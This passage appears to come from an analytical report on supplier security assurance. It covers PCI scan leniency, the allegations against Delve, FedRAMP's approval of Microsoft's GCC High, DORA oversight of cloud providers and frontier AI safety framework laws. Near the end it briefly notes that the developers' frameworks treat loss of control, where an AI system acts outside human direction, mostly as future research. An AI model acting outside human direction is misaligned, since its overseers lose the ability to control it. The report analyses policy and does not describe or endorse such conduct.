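A certificate also does not compensate customers if the supplier fails. A contract may, but suppliers commonly cap what they will pay. In an invented example, a payroll company has 200 customers who each pay £50,000 a year, and it limits compensation to one year's fee. A serious failure would cost each customer £300,000, or £60m in total, of which the supplier would owe £10m. A control that costs £1m a year and cuts the annual chance of failure from 10% to 5% would prevent an expected £3m of losses a year, but would save the supplier only £500,000. The supplier would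 lose money by adopting it unless customers refused to buy without it. Customers can refuse by demanding a certificate, but this works only if suppliers without the control cannot get one.

Some losses fall on people who have no contract with the supplier, such as the patients whose records criminals stole from Change Healthcare.

### Contracts that leave security out

In some industries, security duties are not written into supplier contracts. For *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, Katulić, Sumina and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups with 11 people from four Croatian system integrators, which install and maintain the computers that control power plants and factories. Participants said that tenders rarely mentioned cybersecurity and that maintenance contracts did not usually define who should watch for attacks or respond to them. Some larger clients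 had run security programmes for four or five years but were only now setting requirements for suppliers.

When an attack stops production, the integrator typically restores a backup without first looking for the cause, so the weakness may remain. One client tried to hide a ransomware attack by recording the cost of replacement equipment as the installation of 100 metres of cable.

Participants disagreed about whether NIS2 would change this. In about half of their comments, they predicted that fines and personal responsibility would make plant owners invest in security. In the other half, they predicted minimal compliance. Several people expected both. One recalled that a 2018 cybersecurity law had changed little and thought companies would obtain "the necessary paperwork and nothing more". Another described a client who needed a safety analysis of a plant. Three companies found errors, but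 the client kept looking until another company declared the plant compliant.

These predictions come from a small group with a commercial interest in the outcome, since integrators can sell more security work if owners have to buy it. The group's accounts of actual contracts are more useful. Participants said that some foreign clients use an alternative to certificates, recording the integrator's screen during remote maintenance and granting access for only a few hours at a time. The client can see that this control is working, although participants said it could slow urgent repairs.

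### Card payments and the deliberately flawed shop

Card companies have built a more formal system. Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council that maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements for anyone who handles card data. The card companies require banks to comply, and the banks require merchants to comply to keep their accounts.

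Merchants fill in a questionnaire about their security and pay a scanning firm to probe their website from outside every quarter. Only merchants with more than about 1 million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit, so the scan is the only outside check for most online shops.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how strict these scans were. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six firms, four of them on the council's approved list. They fixed only what each firm required to pass, then had it scan the shop again. All six firms passed the shop while serious flaws remained.

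| Scanning firm | Price per year | Approved by the council | Flaws found | Found but not requiring a fix | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| B and C (same scanning system) | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| D | $250 | Yes | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| E | $236 | No | 16 | 7 | 20 |
| F | $804 | No | 7 | 4 | 25 |

Some flaws were hard to find. None of the firms noticed that an attacker could send commands to the shop's database through the login form. Four general-purpose website scanners also missed most flaws of this kind, so catching them would require better technology.

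Leniency explains other failures. All six firms found that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only A and D required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict scanning firm may lose customers frustrated by failing. The same incentive made Gujarat's pollution auditors unreliable. A higher price did not guarantee a stricter scan, since B charged six times as much as C for the same result.

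Scanning also leaves much of the standard unchecked. The longest questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. It cannot detect, for instance, whether a shop improperly stores customers' card security codes.

The researchers then ran 17 unobtrusive checks on 1,203 real websites that accepted card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. The most common flaw, at 63% of sites, was loading code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. Fewer sites accepted sensitive information over an unencrypted connection (14%) or exposed a database to the internet (5%), and none had left the default database password in place. The researchers assumed that these sites had passed a scan because banks require one, but they could not confirm it, and some banks may not have checked.

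The council passed the findings to the companies that run its tests of scanning firms. It told the researchers that it regularly changes those tests to stop firms from gaming them, and that it warns or removes firms after customer complaints. It has revised the standard since these experiments, so the results may not apply to today's scans.

Neither experiment measured card theft. In 2013 criminals stole the details of 40 million cards from Target, a retailer that was officially compliant at the time, but one case cannot show how often compliance prevents theft. If banks shared their fraud records, researchers could test the effect of on-site audits by comparing merchants just above and just below the transaction threshold.

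US federal law does not require compliance with PCI DSS, and Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for giving false answers in the questionnaire. The main penalty comes after a breach, when a card company may fine the merchant if non-compliance was the cause. This gives a merchant some reason to care about its actual security, if it expects someone to trace the theft to its shop.

### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

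Technology companies that sell to other businesses commonly provide a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standard. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor assesses them against criteria for security and any optional topics the company has chosen, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

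SOC 2 is a market standard rather than a legal requirement. Laws such as HIPAA or the GDPR may require a company to check its suppliers, and companies use SOC 2 reports as evidence that they have done so. A clean report does not prove that the company or its supplier complies with those laws.

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that is meant to help companies prepare for these audits quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of its clients, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of companies. The main allegations are:

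- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any independent review, and the resulting reports were nearly identical.
- Almost all clients in a six-month period used one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without proper checks.
- The software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.
- Delve published web pages listing security measures that its clients had not adopted.

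According to deepdelver, who is not a neutral source, Delve denied the claims when clients asked about them and blamed jealous competitors.

These are one customer's accusations, not the findings of a court or regulator. The article links to what it describes as leaked reports, so outsiders can check how similar they are. Similar wording would prove little, because auditors often reuse templates. Identical test results for companies with different systems, or conclusions written before the client supplied any evidence, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the reports alone would not show who intended to deceive whom.

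The author's account suggests that some clients had reason to be suspicious. Delve first asked for $15,000 but eventually accepted $6,000, and for that price it also offered certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour simulated attack. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the simulated attack, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The author's company also knew that some of its security policies were inaccurate, but adopted them because it lacked the time to rewrite them. A client that mainly wants a report to show its customers may not object to an easy audit.

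Attackers compromised one of Delve's clients, LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to different AI models. LiteLLM has since renewed its certification through Vanta, another compliance company, as it announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Neither the compromise nor the new report is evidence that LiteLLM's earlier report was false.

Even a sound audit might not have prevented the compromise. An auditor can check that only a few employees can release new software and that each uses a second login factor. But the auditor examines only a sample of past records, and an attacker may later steal a valid login or tamper with an outside tool that the company trusts. A careful audit could reduce the chance of an attack by finding weak controls, but the size of that reduction can't be estimated from a single incident.

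### How FedRAMP approved a Microsoft service it could not fully assess

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. Under the system it used until 2026, a provider hired an accredited assessor to test its service, an agency reviewed the results and decided whether to accept the risk, and FedRAMP checked the package before other agencies reused it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that four agencies had not consistently completed key parts of this process. One of them was the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP.

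In March 2026 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described how FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High, a set of services for sensitive government data that includes email. The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 and began to use it. FedRAMP started its own review that April and asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Three years later, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP still did not have the detail it wanted, even for the email service. It ended the review in October 2023.

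A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team worked through only two of the many services and found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. An internal summary recorded "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reason given in the summary was that refusal would affect several agencies already using it.

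The assessors also had doubts, according to a former FedRAMP reviewer. Coalfire and Kratos, two firms hired by Microsoft, reportedly told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns they were unwilling to raise with the clients who paid them. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

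Microsoft disputes the overall picture. In *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), one of its vice-presidents calls the reporting "flawed" and says the service passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". The company told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams, and that Microsoft had supplied the information in other ways and met the conditions of the authorisation. Lorimer agrees that some items were still open when FedRAMP approved the service and calls this normal practice, but does not respond to the report that the final team examined only two services.

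ProPublica relied partly on anonymous sources, but it also had internal memos, emails and meeting minutes. Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP called the reviewers' findings "pretty damning" when a reporter read them out. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that FedRAMP approved GCC High without settling its reviewers' doubts, but it does not show that the service was insecure. The Chinese hackers who stole officials' emails in 2023 broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had also authorised.

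Each organisation could cite another's check. Microsoft's liaison argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' findings. FedRAMP told agencies to examine the package themselves, although many lack the staff to do so. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", and FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* describes the programme as "not an oversight or enforcement body". Yet agencies and defence contractors had treated its approval as a sign that a product was safe to buy.

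### FedRAMP's new rules

FedRAMP replaced much of this system in June 2026. Assessors must now verify the provider's actual security practices, and FedRAMP no longer asks them for an overall recommendation. Providers report on "Key Security Indicators" instead of describing their security in prose, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). FedRAMP calls these outcome metrics, but they measure a provider's security capabilities rather than breaches or other harm.

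One of FedRAMP's new checks is a quarterly email that every provider must answer. It follows a 2025 emergency warning about Cisco devices that failed to reach many certified providers because they had not maintained their inboxes. In July 2026 the providers of 652 services replied and those of 10 did not, which put the certification of those 10 services at risk (FedRAMP, 2026). The test covers only a small part of security, but providers can pass it only by responding, however good their written policies are.

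FedRAMP has also concluded that monthly vulnerability scans, which most certified services still relied on in mid-2026, are insufficient. From 7 December 2026 it requires providers to prioritise flaws by how exposed they are and whether attackers can exploit them, with a grace period until March 2027.

Faster decisions could help avoid another case like GCC High, because fewer agencies would depend on a service before FedRAMP ruled on it. But FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees when ProPublica investigated, and former staff said it had become little more than a rubber stamp. According to Will, nearly 100 more products had begun the new certification process by November 2026.

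## Financial firms and their shared technology providers

A supplier's certificate covers its controls but does not measure how many customers would lose service together if those controls failed. In finance that number can be large, because many banks, insurers and payment firms rely on the same few cloud and software companies. Since January 2025 the European Union has regulated this dependence through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which imposes duties on financial firms and puts their most important technology suppliers under direct oversight.

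### Concentration risk in numbers

Concentration risk, as in the Change Healthcare attack, can outweigh the benefit of a more reliable provider. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 banks each run their own systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of a major outage in a year. On average, two banks have an outage each year, and the chance that ten or more have one in the same year is about 1 in 29,000. Now suppose that all 100 move to one provider, which has only a 1% chance of a major outage in a year. The average number of banks with an outage halves to one a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 100 have an outage at once.

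| Arrangement | Average failures per year | Chance that ten or more banks fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank runs its own systems | 2 | 1 in 29,000 | Practically zero |
| One provider for all | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two providers with 50 banks each | 1 | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five providers with 20 banks each | 1 | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |

Dividing the banks among several providers makes a total failure very unlikely, but partial failures become more frequent.

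Whether sharing a provider reduces expected harm depends on how much worse a joint outage is than an isolated one. When one bank's systems are down, many customers can pay with another bank's card, but they cannot if every bank is down. Suppose an isolated outage costs £10m. With separate systems, the expected number of bank outages is two a year, at a total cost of £20m. A shared provider halves the expected number to one, but if a joint outage costs £50m per bank, the expected annual cost rises to £50m. In the residual risk formula, £40m of that £50m is D, the harm that the new arrangement creates. Sharing reduces the expected cost only if a joint outage costs less than £20m per bank.

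An individual bank has little reason to make this calculation, because its own chance of an outage has fallen from 2% to 1%, and customers and other firms bear much of the extra cost of a joint failure. The provider's record will probably look excellent too, since it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a major outage.

The example assumes that separate systems fail independently, which makes them look safer than they are. Banks that run their own computers often use the same operating system and security software.

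### CrowdStrike and Amazon

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed computers that firms ran themselves as well as computers they rented. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of these machines, however, belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed could not restart normally, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix, which monitors and insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, including more than $1 billion at banks.

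Many customers had set their computers to delay installing new versions of CrowdStrike's software as a precaution. But those settings did not apply to this type of update, which carried data about new threats, so the control failed even where firms had implemented it properly. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

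The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began in the system that directs customers' requests to a database service in northern Virginia. Amazon ran three copies of the program that updates the service's internet addresses, so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy fell behind and applied an old set of addresses just as another was deleting old sets, which left the service with no address. Amazon restored the database within about three hours, but other services that depended on it did not recover until the afternoon, about 15 hours after the outage began. Running three copies gave no protection because they all followed the same flawed procedure.

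The fault was in Virginia, but the outage disrupted British banks such as Lloyds and Halifax, as well as American payment and trading apps. A bank that keeps its data in Europe may still rely on a service that runs elsewhere, either directly or through a supplier.

More shared outages followed in 2026. A Google Cloud failure affected several European financial firms for hours in October, and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours in November, according to the Reuters article *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, published by CNA.

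### What DORA requires of financial firms

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to most regulated financial firms in the EU, including banks, insurers, investment firms, fund managers and crypto-asset companies. Mondaq groups their duties, most of which are process rules, under four headings: managing technology risk, reporting incidents, testing systems and controlling the risk from suppliers.

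The testing duty is more demanding for some large banks, which must let ethical hackers attack their live systems with real criminals' methods at least every three years. Around 80 banking groups have been notified of this requirement, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar for officials and industry. These tests can reveal gaps that a review of documents would miss, although each covers only one institution.

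Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, recording which service each supplier provides and which of the firm's functions depend on it. They must also include about 20 specified clauses in every contract. This takes banks a great deal of time, according to *Un an après l'application effective de DORA*, an article in the French technology magazine Alliancy. Banks complain that the largest American providers have more bargaining power than they do. The banks want the European Commission to write standard contracts.

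Malta's financial supervisor found in 2025 that compliance had improved but was still incomplete. Some firms' contracts lacked the required clauses, and in some cases there was no formal contract (Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter*, 2026). The review scored firms on the controls they had in place, so it measured compliance rather than outages.

Even full compliance would leave some of the joint risk. A Danish official at the Eurofi seminar said that DORA strengthens individual institutions but does not by itself guarantee that critical services will continue across the sector. Denmark has planned separately for the loss of a key institution or system. It looked for single points of failure across the whole financial infrastructure and in December 2025 published recommendations for extra safety nets.

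### The first year of direct oversight

The registers also help regulators identify the most important suppliers. Three EU bodies, for banking, insurance and securities, used them to assess how many important functions each supplier supported and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 providers as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the French companies Orange and Capgemini. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also includes data centres, network operators and makers of specialist financial software.

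The banking authority leads the oversight of all 19 providers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). A separate examination team, with staff from the EU bodies and national supervisors, covers each provider. The teams assess the provider's risks, plan and carry out examinations, make recommendations and follow them up. EIOPA, the insurance authority, stresses that this oversight does not replace a bank's own duty to manage its suppliers.

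The overseers can demand information, inspect premises and, in certain circumstances, impose penalties, as Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports. They have less power to enforce their recommendations. DORA gives a provider 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why not. If it refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell financial firms to suspend their use of the service. This is hard to do when banks cannot quickly replace the provider, since a suspension could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that regulators' control over American cloud companies could be limited, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

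The oversight has been fully operational only since January 2026, according to a contribution published by Eurofi (2026). At the March seminar, a large cloud provider described its first contacts with the overseers as constructive but said the work was still at an early stage. Because the overseers examine the provider, it has good reason to speak well of them.

Orange's audit had already lasted a year when Alliancy reported on it, and the company did not expect the result before February 2027. Séverine Zerbib, a legal director at its business division, said the auditors had needed time to understand the company. They insisted on examining all of Orange, not just the division that serves financial firms. During the audit, Orange reduced about 30 points of concern to nine by improving its governance, record-keeping and procedures. Some of those changes may make failures less likely, but the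 number of resolved points does not measure how often the service fails.

Two designated providers, Google and Microsoft, had serious outages during this first year. Nobody knows how many outages there would have been without the oversight, and the examiners had had little time to get such large, complicated systems changed, so the outages do not prove that the oversight failed. Officials still plan to widen it and expect to designate AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in future, according to CNA.

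### The first incident report

In June 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities published their first annual count of serious technology failures, the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents*. It covers 3,383 incidents, or 0.18 per firm subject to DORA. Banks reported more than 60% of them and payment firms another 16%.

| Feature of the incident | Share of the 3,383 |
|---|---|
| System failure | 51% |
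| External event | 27% |
| Payment-related | 18% |
| Cybersecurity | 10% |
| Originated with a third party | 29% |
| Affected more than one country | 31% |
| Affected more than ten countries | 8% |
| Affected no clients or fewer than 1,000 | Almost 60% |
| Affected more than a million transactions | 1% |

The first four categories overlap, because firms could choose more than one. "Third party" also includes other financial firms and infrastructure operators, as well as technology companies. The report does not show how many incidents began at the 19 critical providers. The supervisors plan to find out by linking incident reports to the registers of contracts.

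Two of the largest events of the year did not involve cloud companies. On 27 February a storage component failed in the central banks' own settlement systems, stopping large payments for about ten hours and delaying some salaries and pensions. The fault was extremely rare, and nobody had seen it before in similar systems. On 28 April a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The main banks' data centres kept running on generators as intended, but many people still could not pay because the rest of the payment chain had no such protection. Customers lost their internet connections, and shops' card terminals ran out of battery.

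The low share of cybersecurity incidents is weak evidence that safeguards generally work, although the supervisors take it as a sign that they do. Ten per cent of 3,383 is still about 340 incidents, and the percentage would fall if ordinary system failures became more common, even with no improvement in security. A survey of banks that the report cites provides better evidence. The share of banks with at least one successful attack that led to a major incident fell from 35% to 28% between two rounds of the survey. But the survey also found that attacks had become less frequent, so the fall may be due to fewer attacks rather than better safeguards.

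### How far the count reflects real failures

Every affected firm must file its own report, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. This happens most often in groups of small banks that share a computer system. If 100 banks share a provider, a single outage there would add 100 incidents to the total. About 980 reports (29%) involved incidents that originated with third parties, but these may reflect far fewer separate failures.

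Differences between countries are also hard to explain. According to GRC Report's *Austria's FMA & OeNB Point to Early Gains One Year Into DORA*, outside providers accounted for almost two-thirds of reported incidents in Austria in 2025. That is more than twice the EU share. Austrian firms may depend more on outside providers or classify causes differently, or several firms may have reported the same failures.

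French banks object that they have to report too much. Jérôme Raguenes of the French Banking Federation told Alliancy that 30% to 40% of reported incidents should not have been declared. In cooperative banking groups, each regional bank is a separate legal entity and files its own report, although one report from the group would contain the same information. Banks must file the first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, when staff are still trying to restore the service. Other EU laws set different deadlines, such as 24 or 72 hours, and define a serious incident differently.

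The complaint is plausible, given that so many "major" incidents affected few or no clients. But banks benefit from lighter reporting, and the 30% to 40% figure comes from their trade body. Small incidents can also be useful to supervisors, because a fault that briefly affects one bank may later halt operations at fifty. Duplicate reports would help supervisors measure concentration if reports of the same event shared a label. Supervisors could then count the failures and the firms each one affected. DORA's reporting rules already let a provider file one combined report for all its affected customers under certain conditions.

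Other errors lower the count. The supervisors suspect that banks under-reported payment problems. The supervisors also excluded about 15% of notified incidents because no final report had arrived by February 2026. Those incidents may include some of the most serious, since complicated failures take longer to investigate.

The cost data are even poorer. Firms reported a cost of zero for almost 40% of incidents and left the field blank for another 15%. The supervisors doubt the zeros because staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost. A separate annual report on losses may provide better figures, but some firms in Cyprus, for example, had until 30 September 2026 to submit their first one, according to AGPLAW's *CySEC DORA Reporting Requirements For September* (2026).

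### Why one year cannot show whether DORA works

No comparable count exists for the years before DORA. Banks and payment firms have had to report major incidents since 2018 under an earlier law on payment services, but that law covered fewer firms and used different rules. A fall in 2026 would also be hard to interpret. If regulators accepted the French banks' argument and dropped a third of reports, the total would fall from 3,383 to about 2,250 even if firms had just as many outages.

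The 2025 figures can also serve only as a baseline for the law's oversight of critical providers, which did not start in earnest until 2026.

Almost all the firms came under DORA on the same day, but three countries outside the EU adopted the law later: Liechtenstein in February 2025, Norway in July 2025 and Iceland in January 2026. Researchers could, for example, compare outages at Norwegian and Danish banks in the first half of 2025 if they had a measure that did not depend on DORA reports, such as the share of card payments that failed. With half a year of data from a few dozen banks, though, they could detect only a large effect. Many firms had also prepared before the deadline.

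The most serious failures are also the rarest, so even a decade without one would be weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose each of the 19 providers has a 1% chance a year of a catastrophic outage, and oversight halves that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of such outages would fall from 1.9 to 0.95. Even without oversight, there would be a 15% chance of having none in that time.

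More common failures could show sooner whether DORA reduces risk. An official at the Eurofi seminar said that 38% of major incidents reported by banks relate to changes in their technology, such as installing new software. If DORA makes firms test changes more carefully, the data should show fewer such incidents within a few years, provided that supervisors define them consistently and account for the number of changes.

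### Does regulation itself cause concentration?

Some critics argue that rules on data and security push firms towards the largest suppliers, which can best afford to comply. The best-known evidence comes from websites, most of which use outside vendors for tasks such as advertising, measuring visits and hosting content. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR became enforceable in May 2018.

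Within a week, the sites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17% on a standard index that adds up the squares of their market shares. Two equal vendors score 0.5 on this index, and a pair with 90% and 10% scores 0.82. Most of the increase was among vendors that use personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share. Requests for visitors' consent did not explain the increase. One plausible reason is that a site shares responsibility for what its vendors do with personal data, and a large company with its own lawyers may seem a safer choice.

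The effect was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels. Concentration stayed higher only in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore good evidence that a rule can increase concentration, at least for a time and where firms expect enforcement. But it measured market shares, not failures. A site that drops a vendor also has one fewer company that could lose its visitors' data.

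Banks and cloud providers may respond differently from websites and advertising vendors, because a website can remove an advertising tool in minutes, while a bank can take years to move its main systems. Any concentration that DORA caused would probably build up more slowly and be much harder to reverse.

DORA could favour large suppliers, partly because they can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more customers. A supplier that spends £1m to satisfy its financial customers spends £100,000 per bank if it has ten and £1,000 if it has a thousand. The cloud provider at the Eurofi seminar had offered contract terms adapted to DORA since 2024, so a bank could sign them without drafting its own, whereas a small supplier might have to negotiate each clause. Designation may also become a selling point, as FedRAMP's approval did. According to EIOPA, a supplier that is not on the critical list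 can pay €50,000 to be considered for it. Direct oversight has the opposite effect, because it imposes fees and long audits on the largest providers but not on most of their smaller rivals.

However, DORA cannot have created the concentration it regulates. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure by late 2022, according to the research firm Synergy, more than two years before the law applied. Economies of scale explain much of this concentration. Data centres, networks and software are expensive to build but relatively cheap to extend to another customer, and a large provider can spread the cost of specialist engineers across millions of users.

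Large providers may also be more secure, which would give firms a good reason to choose them with or without a rule. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software and broke into tens of thousands of organisations that ran it on their own servers. Customers of Microsoft's hosted email service were not affected. Organisations with their own servers had to install the fix themselves, and many were slow to do so. But in 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read hosted email at 22 organisations, none of which could have prevented the theft. The two cases fit the example of the 100 banks, in which a provider fails less often than its customers would but exposes many of them at once. Two cases are too few to show whether using a large provider halves the risk.

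Rules can also make firms more alike even when their suppliers stay the same. CNA reports that Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, as AI finds flaws faster. A short deadline would lead many firms to install the same update at almost the same time, so a faulty update would do more damage unless the supplier released it in stages.

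Regulators could use DORA's registers to check whether concentration is increasing. Firms have to keep the registers up to date, so regulators could count each year how many important functions depend on each provider. They could also check whether small suppliers lose customers faster in services where the new contract rules are hardest to meet. A rise in concentration would not by itself prove that DORA was responsible. If concentration rose no faster than among similar firms outside the EU, scale would be the more likely cause.

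## Safety frameworks required of frontier AI developers

European financial regulators expect to treat AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical suppliers to banks. These developers are already subject to laws specific to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these laws centre on the frontier AI framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from these models. Twelve companies had written one voluntarily by late 2025. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since created legal duties based on these frameworks.

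### What the laws require

A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, require it to follow that framework, or set a maximum level of risk. Developers now commonly have to publish a framework and follow it, but no American state has set a maximum level of risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500m, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and publish a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment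 of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law prescribes no particular standards, according to the analysis, and California does not judge whether a framework is any good. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because they face penalties of up to $1m per violation and specific commitments are easier to break than vague ones.

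New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The legislature had passed a stricter version that banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Illinois passed a similar law on 6 July 2026, which also requires an annual independent third-party audit from 2028, according to National Law Review. California's legislators had included audits in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but left them out of SB 53.

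The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a level of safety. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the Code, a developer gives a framework to the European Commission's AI Office and goes ahead with a model only if the developer judges the systemic risk acceptable. The developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as medical device makers do. But the AI Office can test the model and, if it finds a serious risk, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

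| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, many duties from 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Must publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but signatories of the Code give one to the AI Office |
| Must follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the Code |
| Maximum level of risk | None | None | None | "Acceptable", by criteria the developer proposes |
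| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to about $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, for a single violation in California.

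CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus on frameworks is emerging across these and other state bills. The US federal government, however, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order that aimed to replace state rules with a uniform national policy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, said two months later that it was too soon to judge SB 53's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

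### How strong the frameworks are

A duty to follow a framework can reduce risk only if the framework commits the developer to something useful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

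They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a developer would get by adopting the best practice among the 12 on every criterion. Developers could therefore triple the median score by copying one another.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
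| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The highest score for risk analysis was lower than the highest score in any other category. In the approach that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, a developer first states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each threshold for a measured capability, such as hacking, with a measured strength of safeguards that it has calculated will keep residual risk below the maximum. If a model reaches the capability threshold and the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses. Every developer scored below 25% on stating the maximum, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a stated maximum, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong enough.

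Many of the commitments were also easy to avoid. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Safeguards against loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction, were mostly descriptions of future research.

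Low scores do not prove that the developers are careless. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise, which may be more or less than they do, and recorded whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. Most of them work at SaferAI, which promotes this approach to risk management, and one of them led the paper that supplied the benchmark. A developer that controlled risk well with a different approach would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

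Nobody has shown that developers with higher scores cause less harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts, calls the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain. The scores also predate SB 53, so repeating the exercise could show whether the law has led developers to write firmer or vaguer commitments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

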